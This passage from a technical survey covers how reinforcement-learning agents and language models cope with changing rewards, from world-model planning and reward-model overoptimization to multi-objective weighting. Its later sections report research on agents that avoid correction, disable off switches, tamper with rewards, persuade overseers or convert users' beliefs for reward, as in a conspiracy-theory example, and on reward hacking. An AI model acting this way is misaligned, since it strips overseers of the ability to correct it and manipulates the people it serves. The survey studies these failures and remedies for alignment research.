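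Nijjer then froze each model and retrained only the policy, using imagined experience of the lost task. Dreamer's usual reinforcement learning didn't reliably restore the skill in any of three runs. In the other version, the agent imagined many attempts, scored them with the model and learned to imitate the best quarter. This worked in all three runs without any steps in the real environment. When agents also did this during training, all three kept all four tasks. The experiment was small, and the old rewards stayed correct throughout, so it doesn't test the dilemma in LoCA. But it suggests that an agent could correctly revise its reward model and still fail to change its behaviour to match.

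*Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second network to produce small corrections to a world model from a few episodes in a new environment. In families of tasks that varied in dynamics, body and reward, this method adapted better than further gradient training or supplying the episodes as context. But the new environment must come from a family known in advance. The DreamerV3 robots in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) adapted by continuing to train. A model car needed about 40,000 steps to adapt from simulation to reality and 10,000 to adapt to a single change in its dynamics. The paper leaves changes of reward to future work.

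### Planning from data without rewards

If the model never learns a reward, it can't hold a stale one. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, trained a latent model on recorded states and actions alone. An encoder h turns each image into a latent state, and a predictor estimates the next latent state from the current one and the action. To reach a goal, the agent searches for the actions that minimize

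cost = Σₜ ‖ h(goal) − ẑₜ ‖

where ẑₜ is the predicted latent state after t steps. It replans after every action. To change the task, the user changes the cost and leaves the model alone.

They compared this planner with four goal-conditioned methods and with Hilbert policies, the zero-shot method based on travel time. The agent was a dot that had to move from one room to another through a door. The table shows success rates when about a third of the recorded trajectories passed through the door, and when none did.

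| Method | Some trajectories cross | None cross |
|---|---|---|
| Hilbert policies (zero-shot) | 100% | 100% |
| Best goal-conditioned method | 96% | 26% |
| Latent planner | 80% | 34% |

The planner came last of the six methods when good data was plentiful. Sobal and colleagues suggest that it gains less from good trajectories because it learns the dynamics rather than a policy. It did best when data was scarce, succeeding almost half the time with a few thousand transitions.

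The planner's main advantage appeared when the task or the surroundings changed. In one test, the dot had to avoid a pursuer, so the researchers flipped the sign of the planner's cost and reversed the direction given to the Hilbert policy. The planner escaped more often and kept a greater distance. The goal-conditioned methods couldn't be tested because they can't be told to avoid a state. In another test, the agents trained in as few as five mazes and then had to navigate new ones. Only the planner did so reliably, although every method could solve a single fixed maze.

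These were simple navigation tasks without randomness. A single predicted future can be misleading when outcomes are uncertain and mistakes are permanent, such as when a shortcut crosses thin ice. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (November 2026) addresses this by sampling several futures for each plan, including some in which the agent falls through the ice. The samples are used to estimate how likely each outcome is, which an average forecast like the Doom agent's leaves out.

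### Errors that build up over a long plan

Li and colleagues, who proposed predicting distant states directly in August 2026, also show how fast errors can grow when a world model chains one-step forecasts. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most ε, and the environment multiplies any existing difference between two states by at most Λ per step. The error after k + 1 steps is then at most ε + Λeₖ, where eₖ is the error after k steps. After K steps this adds up to

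e_K ≤ ε (1 + Λ + Λ² + … + Λᴷ⁻¹)

With ε at 0.01, the limit after 100 steps is 0.1 if Λ is 0.9, 1 if Λ is 1, and about 1,380 if Λ is 1.1. These are worst cases, but a walking robot that makes and breaks contact with the ground can easily have a Λ above 1. One-step training adds to the problem because it weights every transition equally, even though an early error does far more damage than a late one when differences grow.

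Their direct method avoids this build-up but is harder to train, because the effect of 100 actions is harder to learn than the effect of one. For a one-legged hopper with random actions, the direct model's squared error at one step was 0.37, compared with 0.01 for a physics-based model that predicts step by step. At 100 steps the two were about equal. With data from a trained policy, the direct model's error at 100 steps was 0.27, compared with 30 for the step-by-step model. Direct models trained on at most 50 steps quickly became inaccurate beyond that range.

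Many rewards require forecasts of intermediate steps, so the model predicts each step separately from the same starting state. Li and colleagues generated 70 frames of the game *Pong* this way. However, the model isn't constrained to make these predictions consistent with one another, and the researchers haven't yet used it to plan.

Planning at two levels can also limit the build-up. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a coarse model predicts over long stretches and sets subgoals, and a finer model plans the actions that reach each one. Neither model uses rewards in training, so the agent can still take on a new goal immediately.

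### The cost of planning at every step

An agent with a trained policy runs its network once per action. A planner that compares 500 sequences of 50 actions makes 25,000 one-step predictions before each action. Sobal and colleagues found that evaluating their planner took about 100 times as long as evaluating the methods with trained policies.

Planning takes less time when the model predicts latent states instead of images. *LaLa-World* (2026) compares the two kinds of model with the same image encoder and training data. The latent model planned better than one that generates its forecasts by repeatedly removing noise, and it took less time to train and to plan. Replanning less often also saves time. The agent in the thin-ice study predicts in blocks of five actions and carries out several blocks before it replans, although it then reacts later to surprises. Predicting several possible futures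 for each plan takes more time.

Where speed matters, Sobal and colleagues suggest training a policy to imitate the planner. The agent would then act as fast as any other agent, but it would have to repeat that training for every new reward.

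## Changing what a language model is rewarded for

An agent with a world model can plan for a new reward without changing the model. A language model usually can't, because reinforcement learning stores what it learns about the reward in the same parameters that produce the text. The state is the text so far, each action adds a *token* (a word or part of one), and the model is the policy. The reward typically comes once, for the finished answer.

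### Where the reward comes from

Some answers are either right or wrong, and a program can check them. The program in *Words & Weights* (2026) extracts the final answer to a problem and gives a reward of 1 if it exactly matches the correct answer and −1 otherwise.

For qualities that a program can't check, developers train a reward model on people's choices between two answers. This training uses the same formula as PEBBLE, with answers in place of clips of behaviour.

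A developer can also write the standard down and have a grader apply it. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes a grader that takes a written principle, a question and several answers, and outputs its reasoning, a score for each answer and a ranking. The principle is an input, much like the goal in a goal-conditioned Q-network, whereas an ordinary reward model learns one implicit standard from its training data. The grader is trained to work with principles it hasn't seen.

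### What the developer has to redo

Suppose a company has rewarded its model for thorough answers and now wants short ones. If it uses a reward model trained on people's choices, it has to:

1. write new instructions for the people who compare answers;
2. generate pairs of answers with the current model and collect new choices;
3. retrain the reward model on those choices;
4. train the language model against the new reward model.

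People have to judge the company's old pairs of answers again. The company can't relabel them with a formula, because a record that someone preferred the longer answer doesn't show whether they liked its length or its accuracy.

If the reward comes from an automatic check or a written principle, the company only has to edit the program or text and test that it works as intended. But it still has to retrain the language model, because editing the grader doesn't change the model's answers. Retraining with PPO also requires the model to generate new answers.

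### Why a reward model needs refreshing

A reward model can become unreliable even if the goal stays the same, because the language model's answers change during training. Suppose people usually preferred the longer of two answers, and no answer they saw had more than 300 words. The reward model may learn that longer is better. Because longer answers then score higher, training pushes the language model to write more, until its answers reach 3,000 words. The reward model was not trained on answers that long, so it has not learned that people dislike them. The score keeps rising while the true quality falls, which is called *overoptimization*.

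The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the original model:

reward = R(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here R is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the current policy, π₀ is the model before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty slows the drift but doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether refreshing the reward model helps. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges so that they could measure true quality. They then trained a language model with 410 million parameters against a second reward model, which was much smaller than the first and had been trained on data labelled with the first one's preferences. In each of four rounds, they collected the first reward model's preferences between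 the language model's latest answers to 1,000 instructions, retrained the smaller reward model, and trained the language model for 6,000 steps.

In the first round, true quality fell below zero once the policy moved far from the original model. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same distance, provided each round restarted the policy from the original model. Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

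Continuing from the previous round's policy worked much worse than restarting. Policies that had exploited the reward model rarely recovered, partly because their answers had become too uniform for further training to help. In Anand and Precup's chain, however, a Q-learning agent that reset its weights at every change did worst. Restarting may have worked better for the language model because it restarted from a version that could already follow instructions.

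The judge's standard never changed in this experiment, so keeping all the comparisons was safe. If it had changed, the old comparisons would have trained the reward model to predict judgments under the old standard, just as old rewards in DreamerV2's replay buffer kept its predictions too high.

### Separate scores for separate attributes

A reward model can instead predict several attributes and leave their weights adjustable. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had people rate answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then trained a network to predict all five ratings from its internal state at the end of the answer, by ordinary regression with squared error. The reward is a weighted sum:

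R(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ zₖ(x, y)

where zₖ is the predicted score for attribute k and wₖ is its weight.

The table shows invented scores for a long answer and a short one. The company first ignores verbosity, then gives it a weight of −0.5.

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity | Reward with weights (1, 1, 0) | Reward with weights (1, 1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
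| Short answer | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |

The new weights reverse the ranking without any new ratings. The short answer scores higher whenever the weight for verbosity is below −1/3. A reward model that had learned only the totals, 7 and 6, would need new training data to make the same change.

Wang and colleagues collected ratings for two answers to each of 10,681 prompts. Their reward model, built on Llama 3 70B, picked the better of two answers 88.8% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test. The same network trained on an older set of simple preferences scored 73.9%. Much of the gain probably came from better data, because training on *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier dataset with the same five attributes, gave only 66.1%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that separate scores are better than simple preferences. At least three people rated each answer in the new dataset, and the researchers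 and their contractor discarded about half of all ratings.

Separate scores can also make a reward model worse at judging overall quality. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) found that differences in style, such as verbosity, could dominate the decision in easier comparisons. Also training the network on simple preferences reduced this bias.

Some weights are also safer to change than others. People's ratings for helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, so the data contained few answers that were helpful but wrong. The network therefore has few examples from which to learn the difference, as with the objects that were always orange boxes or blue triangles. Verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, so changing its weight should be more reliable.

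Someone also has to choose the weights. *REMOR* (2025), which trains a model to write peer reviews, fits them to people's preferences. Some weights first came out negative, which made no sense for the qualities of a good review, so the final method allows only positive ones. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats the ideal weights as depending on the prompt and the answers being compared, since factual accuracy may matter a lot in one case and hardly at all in another.

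An attribute that nobody rated can't be used as a goal, just as the Doom agent can't use a measurement it never recorded. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) avoids this problem for attributes that users define themselves. It finds a few relevant examples and has a language model score new answers against them, without training a new reward model.

### Why finished answers are easier to score

The weighted sum has the same form as the one used with successor features, but the attribute scores describe an answer that already exists. The scores therefore don't require predicting what happens next, and they don't depend on the policy. For example, an answer's length is the same whichever policy wrote it. The scores may still be inaccurate for answers unlike those in the training data.

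New weights can therefore take effect immediately. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, distinguishes using rewards to train a model from using them during or after generation, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. In the simplest version of the second approach, the model writes several answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. If the two answers in the table were the candidates, the company could change one weight and users would get the short answer. But the system has to generate every candidate, and if the model never writes a short answer, changing the weights won't produce one.

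### Putting the goal in the prompt

Developers can also train the model to follow a goal stated in its prompt. SteerLM, a method from 2023, labels training answers with attribute scores and fine-tunes the model to produce each answer when given that answer's scores. A user can then ask for low verbosity, for example. Rewards-in-Context (2024) does the same with scores from several reward models. Both are forms of return-conditioned supervised learning, but lucky outcomes are less of a problem because the score depends on the text itself. Users need to know which scores are achievable, since there may be no answer that gets the maximum score on two conflicting attributes.

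A newer method, MAESTRO (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026, *Which Preferences to Train On?*), uses weights instead of target scores. Each prompt begins with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and PPO trains the model on the reward with those weights. As training proceeds, the method trains more on the weights for which the model currently does worst.

A test of MAESTRO used Llama 2 7B and BeaverTails, a dataset of questions that often raise safety concerns, with 11 settings of the weights for harmlessness and helpfulness. Training a separate model for each setting took 101.94 GPU-hours, while MAESTRO took 8.95. Training one separate model takes about as long as MAESTRO, so a developer who needs only one setting saves almost no GPU time.

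The saving didn't obviously reduce quality. MAESTRO's trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness were at least as good as those of the separately trained models. Its average weighted reward was 1.32, compared with 0.83 for Rewards-in-Context. When the researchers scored the same answers with different reward models, MAESTRO kept its lead but Rewards-in-Context did very badly, which suggests that Rewards-in-Context had fitted the quirks of the original reward models. On a summarization task, MAESTRO came third of five methods, scoring 0.60 compared with 0.67 for the best.

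The range of goals in training affected the results, as it did for the Doom agent. Of three fixed ways to sample the weights, the one that favoured nearly equal weights was best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness. The model generalized to some extent. When prompted with a pair of objectives it hadn't trained on together, it gave answers that covered a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model's, though both pairs included helpfulness.

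### Averaging the parameters of several models

*Rewarded soups*, a method from 2023, trains one copy of a model for each reward, all from the same starting point, and then averages their parameters:

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ θᵢ

Here θᵢ contains the parameters of the copy trained on reward i, and the λs are usually the user's weights. Changing the weights only requires averaging the parameters again, and the averaged model runs as fast as a single model.

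The average may not be the best compromise, however. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, illustrate this with a model that has only two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The first reward is highest at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). If the user weights them equally, averaging these points gives (2, 0), where the weighted reward is −3.5. The best point is (2, −0.6), where it is −2.6. Averaging misses this point because it ignores that r₂ falls four times as steeply as r₁ when y moves away from each reward's best value. Xie and colleagues instead train each copy on a mixture of the rewards. With mixtures of 60:40 and 40:60, the average is about (2, −0.58), very close to the best point. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) adds that if the copies differ too much, the merged model can do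 badly on every objective.

In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on three tasks, again with Llama 2 7B. They used 11 sets of weights for the two-objective task and 21 for each three-objective task. The table shows the total training time and the average weighted reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | GPU-hours | Safety-related questions | Summaries | General assistant |
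|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training for each set of weights | 944 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Averaged parameters (rewarded soups) | 152 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Mixed token predictions | 152 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Target scores in the prompt (Rewards-in-Context) | 45 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Evolutionary soups | 502 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Averaging took about a sixth as long as separate training and lost quality only on the assistant task. Separate training optimizes directly for each set of weights, so it's surprising that it didn't score higher on every task. Kong and colleagues ran it only once per set, and reinforcement learning can be unstable, so its scores probably understate what it can achieve.

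The saving also depends on how often the weights change. On the safety task, the initial supervised training took 5 GPU-hours and training for each set of weights added 10, while rewarded soups took 25 in total. Averaging therefore saves time only when there are three or more sets of weights.

The user's weights are not always the best mixing weights. When Kong and colleagues chose the best mixture separately for each prompt, the weighted reward rose by up to 13% on the safety task and 25% on summaries. Their method gets closer to this result with small networks that choose the mixture at each layer of the model. It takes 502 GPU-hours, 350 of them for a search that repeatedly varies these networks and keeps the best ones. The method also has to run every copy of the model for each token.

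### Guiding an answer while the model writes it

The "mixed token predictions" in the table come from a 2024 method that combines the copies' predictions for each next token instead of their parameters. It scored about the same as averaging the parameters, but it has to run every copy for each token.

Value models, which predict the final score of a half-written answer, can also guide the writing. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) trains one for each objective, using the reward that the finished answer received. While writing, the system samples several continuations, computes a weighted combination of each one's predicted values, and keeps the continuation with the best result. In that paper, the system picks the weights to protect whichever objective is doing worst, but a user could supply them instead.

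For example, a value model might predict a final verbosity of 3.5 for an answer that begins "There are several factors to consider" and 1.5 for one that begins "Yes, because". If the user now wants short answers, the system can choose the second opening without retraining either model. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that choosing between continuations in a similar way predictably shifted the balance between objectives without further training.

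This approach reduces training but slows generation. One version in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) keeps B unfinished answers, samples B continuations of each and keeps the best B. When B is 4, the system generates 16 blocks of text for every block in the final answer.

Predictions about a half-written answer again depend on the policy, because the policy determines how the answer continues. The opening "There are several factors to consider" leads to a long answer only if the model usually continues that way. A value model trained on unguided answers predicts what happens if the guidance stops, so its predictions may be wrong for a system that keeps steering towards brevity.

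### When the model acts over many steps

Writing an answer is simpler than most control problems. The next state is always the old text plus the chosen token, so the only uncertainty is about what the model itself will write. If the model also runs programs or talks to a user, the next state can also depend on results and replies that it doesn't control.

Suppose a coding agent can fix a bug with a quick patch or by reorganizing the program first. A reward model can score the readability of each change as soon as the agent makes it. But if the company puts less weight on speed and more on avoiding future bugs, the agent also needs to forecast how many bugs each option will lead to before choosing its first edit. That forecast depends on how the agent will write and test later code under the new reward weights.

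## Agents that can influence how their reward changes

In every case so far, the reward changed for reasons outside the agent's control. But a recommender system can change what its users like, and an assistant can flatter the people who rate it. When an agent's actions affect how its reward changes, it matters whether the agent judges those actions by its current reward or its future one.

### Two days in the corridor

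Suppose the agent walks through the corridor once today and once tomorrow, with no discounting. Today the reward is 4 for leaving by L and 2 for leaving by R, so the agent leaves by L. Tonight the owner plans to inspect the agent and lower the reward for L to 1. The agent can accept the inspection, give up 1 unit of reward to avoid it, or give up 2 units to persuade the owner to give 10 for leaving by R.

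The table shows how three kinds of agent add up the two days.

| Choice today | What the agent will do tomorrow | Counts rewards as it receives them | Uses today's reward and expects its behaviour to change | Uses today's reward and expects to keep pursuing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the inspection | Leave by R | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 2 = 6 | **4 + 4 = 8** |
| Avoid the inspection | Leave by L | 3 + 4 = 7 | **3 + 4 = 7** | 3 + 4 = 7 |
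| Persuade the owner | Leave by R | **2 + 10 = 12** | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

The agent that counts rewards as it receives them steers the owner towards a reward that is easy to earn. An agent that uses today's reward gains nothing from a generous reward tomorrow, but it avoids the inspection if it foresees that the new reward will make it leave by R. The agent in the last column accepts the correction only because it wrongly expects a total of 8, when it actually receives 6. It doesn't value being corrected, so it would avoid the inspection if attending carried a larger penalty than avoiding it.

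*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses similar agents that can rewrite their own goals, calling them hedonistic, realistic and ignorant, in the order of the table's columns. A hedonistic agent does best by giving itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step, whatever happens. With a discount factor of 0.9, this adds up to 10, the highest possible total. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in itself and may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself, but it resists designers who want to correct a badly specified goal.

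*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) argued that an agent won't change its goal if it judges the change by its current goal. The paper's proof assumed that the agent changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement. The 2016 proof also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

### Which learning methods behave like which agent

Q-learning trains on rewards as it receives them, so it can behave like the first agent. Suppose it practises the two days many times as a single episode, and its state includes the rewards currently in force. Once it has tried persuasion often enough, its stored value for persuading rises to 12, without it needing to understand the owner. If each day is a separate episode, its values don't include rewards received after the exit, so it has no reason to give up reward today to influence tomorrow's rewards.

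Q-learning can also ignore some later changes. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose chosen actions may be overridden. They proved that tabular Q-learning converges to the values it would have without interventions, provided the agent observes the action actually carried out and keeps trying every action in every state. It ignores the interventions because its target assumes the agent will take the best action next, even if a supervisor will prevent it.

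Sarsa, a related method, can instead use the action that actually comes next. In one test, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. In another, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions then became random. Q-learning drank the whisky but did not disable the off switch. This version of Sarsa disabled the off switch and avoided the whisky, as did a method that searches for the policy with the highest total reward. If the designers had treated drunkenness as part of the environment's transitions, Q-learning would have learned to avoid the whisky too.

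An agent that predicts outcomes and scores them with today's weights resembles one of the other two agents in the table, depending on the behaviour its forecasts assume. The Doom agent kept the same goal throughout each training episode, so it forecasts as if its goal will stay the same. A planner that searches for a sequence of actions and assumes it will carry out the whole sequence does the same. A planner that simulates how it will replan under tomorrow's reward has a reason to prevent the change.

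These agents have a motive to steer the reward if the outcomes they predict include the reward itself. For example, if one of the measurements is the owner's approval and it has a positive weight, the agent can raise its score by influencing the owner.

### Agents that foresee a change and agents that ignore it

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, examine this difference in a grid world with rocks and diamonds. The reward is

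reward = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each reward setting θ is 1 or −1, and the agent can flip it by standing on a particular tile. The designers want diamonds, but the initial settings reward rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both settings.

An agent that maximizes the rewards it receives sets both values to 1 and collects everything. The paper's first fix is *current-reward optimization*, in which the agent scores all future states with its current reward function. If the agent takes later changes to that function into account, it leaves the tiles alone but avoids the user, because it would stop collecting rocks if corrected. If it ignores later changes, it neither touches the tiles nor avoids the user.

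For agents that ignore later changes, this result requires two assumptions:

- The reward function is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise the agent might change its reward to convince others that it will cooperate.
- The score that today's reward function gives a future state doesn't depend on which reward function is in force by then.

Agents that take changes into account also need a third assumption, that they cannot learn anything about how the world works from changes in the reward. Without it, such an agent might alter its reward to learn something from the user's reaction.

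Neither agent is better in every case. Everitt and colleagues recommend choosing based on whether protecting the reward from accidents matters more than letting people change it. Agents that ignore changes may also contradict themselves, for example by moving rocks into the goal area and later removing them. They don't prepare for a new goal either, so they may make it unachievable.

Current-reward optimization doesn't stop an agent from faking its measurements. In a second version of the grid world, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. The paper suggests basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the raw image, but this works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

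### Learning a reward while pursuing it

Another remedy is to treat the reward as unknown and have the agent learn it. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) ask when an agent can do this without influencing the answer. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts that parent's answer as its goal. Becoming a banker is easier and gives 10 under the banker reward, while becoming a doctor gives 1 under the doctor reward.

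They call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the right reward depends only on the environment and the agent merely discovers which environment it is in:

P(R | history) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

Here R is a reward function and μ runs over the possible environments. A weaker condition is that the process is *unriggable*, meaning that the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the agent might learn is the same whatever policy it follows.

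Whether the child's question meets these conditions depends on what the child believes about the parents:

- If they always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because either parent reveals the same fact.
- If their answers are independent and each is equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor", the process is unriggable but influenceable. Asking either parent gives the same odds, but when they disagree, the choice of parent decides the goal.
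- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks its own goal by picking whom to ask.

An agent with a riggable process may choose an action that is worse than an alternative under every possible goal. Suppose asking the mother lowers both rewards by 1. The child still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 for asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues proved that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. Every riggable process leads to such a sacrifice under some relabelling of its reward functions.

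An unriggable process can still lead an agent to work against its original goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it earns the reward if its opponent wins. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals.

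The paper's remedy is to use the reward that the agent *would have learned* if it had followed a fixed default policy. For example, its goal could be whatever a person would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can write its own message, but that doesn't change what the person would have written.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this with Q-learning in a small grid world, where each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. The agent's state included its current belief about the reward. The default policy was to ask the mother, so they counted her answer as correct.

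| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent, by its own estimate | Ordinary agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, equal odds | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always agree, equal odds | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent walked to the mother and asked her, even though it could already predict her answer, because only asking made the easy goal certain. In the second, it avoided both parents. As long as it didn't ask, it gave the banker reward a weight of one half, and 10 at half weight is more than 1 at full weight. In the third, it asked the father because he was closer.

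The main limitation is that people usually want to correct a reward while the agent is running. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process that allows this is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to settle much of it in advance. The counterfactual agent may also ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it under the default policy. An uninfluenceable process also doesn't stop an agent from using unacceptable means to learn faster, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

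### When people's preferences can change

Uninfluenceable learning assumes that there is a right answer for the agent to find. But the person's preferences may themselves change, partly because of what the agent does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. In addition to the ordinary state s, it has a variable θ for the person's preferences, beliefs and mood. An action can change both, with probabilities

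T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be good under one and bad under another.

In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob. The first showing has a reward of −100 under Bob's original preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing has a reward of 100 under his new preferences. If the system counts each reward by Bob's preferences at the time, three showings give a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone gives 0. A system that plans at least three steps ahead therefore gets more reward by converting Bob.

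A more general theorem covers problems with two sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without the change, causing the change becomes optimal once the system plans far enough ahead. Planning less far ahead doesn't always prevent harmful influence, because some of it is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later.

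Using Bob's initial preferences throughout has its own problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training starts, the system acts to keep him one, even if he later changes his mind by chance. Refreshing the reward model may not help, because Bob would restate the preferences the system has preserved.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives:

| Objective | What judges the system's actions | Main weakness |
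|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Preferences at each moment | Encourages changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Preferences at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Preferences at the start | Can lock them in or make the person unhappy later |
| Natural shifts | Preferences the person would have had without the system | Can't improve on that development and may still cause harmful influence |
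| Constrained real-time reward | Current preferences, which must develop as they would without the system | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current preferences, one step ahead | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All preferences the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

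ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every possible set of preferences. Among the accepted policies, it picks one for which no alternative is better under some preferences without being worse under others. In Bob's case, the only acceptable policy is to do nothing.

Each objective therefore either risks influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be useful. The evidence consists of small invented examples, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The researchers also assume that they know how preferences change and what "doing nothing" means. They show that the same numbers can describe influence that seems harmful in one story and helpful in another, so even with more knowledge, someone would have to make a moral judgment.

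### Checking new experience against current values

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built the idea of judging changes by current values into ordinary deep reinforcement learning. Their method, MCVL, is meant to stop *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns more of the reward it observes while doing worse at the intended task. The agent learns a reward model as well as Q-values. When a new transition has a reward that differs from the model's prediction by more than a set threshold, the agent:

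1. copies its networks and trains one copy with the new transition and one without it, for the same number of updates;
2. runs both resulting policies, in a simulator or a learned model of the environment;
3. scores both with its current reward model and Q-values, which it keeps frozen during the check;
4. stores the transition only if including it doesn't lower the score.

The score has the same form as an n-step target, with the reward model's predictions in place of observed rewards. The agent discards a rejected transition and restarts the episode. Opryshko and colleagues proved that if these scores are within ε of the true returns, the agent rejects any transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and accepts any that would raise it by more than 2ε.

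The experiments tested MCVL in four grid worlds and on three simulated bodies, with ten runs each. In one grid world, the agent was supposed to push a box upwards but could earn a faulty bonus of 5 by repeatedly pushing it down. In another, a version of rocks and diamonds, a switch made rocks valuable. A simulated arm could earn 50 by holding its tip in a small hidden region for 15 steps. The ordinary learners exploited these flaws, while in all seven tasks MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

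The forecast had to be long because comparing policies after a single update was unreliable, as one update hardly changed the agent's behaviour. By the time the behaviour did change, the Q-values and reward model already favoured the exploit.

But a simpler agent, with the check removed and the reward model frozen after initial training, still matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The simpler agent failed badly in a grid world where a supervisor was sometimes absent, because the frozen model contained errors that the agent exploited. In the remaining task, the comparison wasn't fair, because MCVL had an accurate model of the environment and the simpler agent couldn't use one.

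With MCVL, training on the simulated bodies took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual. MCVL also needs initial data without reward hacking. The researchers collected this data for the grid worlds in versions with the flaw removed, while random behaviour was enough for the simulated bodies. In most tests, the agent used the true environment to compare policies, although a learned model worked in the box task. The check fails if the reward model already rewards the exploit.

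The experiments all kept the intended task the same, so they don't show what MCVL does when the reward really changes. In the corridor, it would reject the change. If the agent starts in cell 3 and discovers that L now gives 1 instead of 4, training with this transition produces a policy that goes right, and training without it produces one that goes left. The current reward model still has L at 4, so it scores going right at 1.62 and going left at 3.24, and the agent discards the transition. It would also discard a transition showing that R had risen to 8.

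It would accept a drop in the reward at L to 3, because both policies would still go left. Changes below the threshold are not checked, so a slow drift in the reward or a slowly growing exploit could get through. To make a large change deliberately, a developer would have to switch off the check or replace the values it uses.
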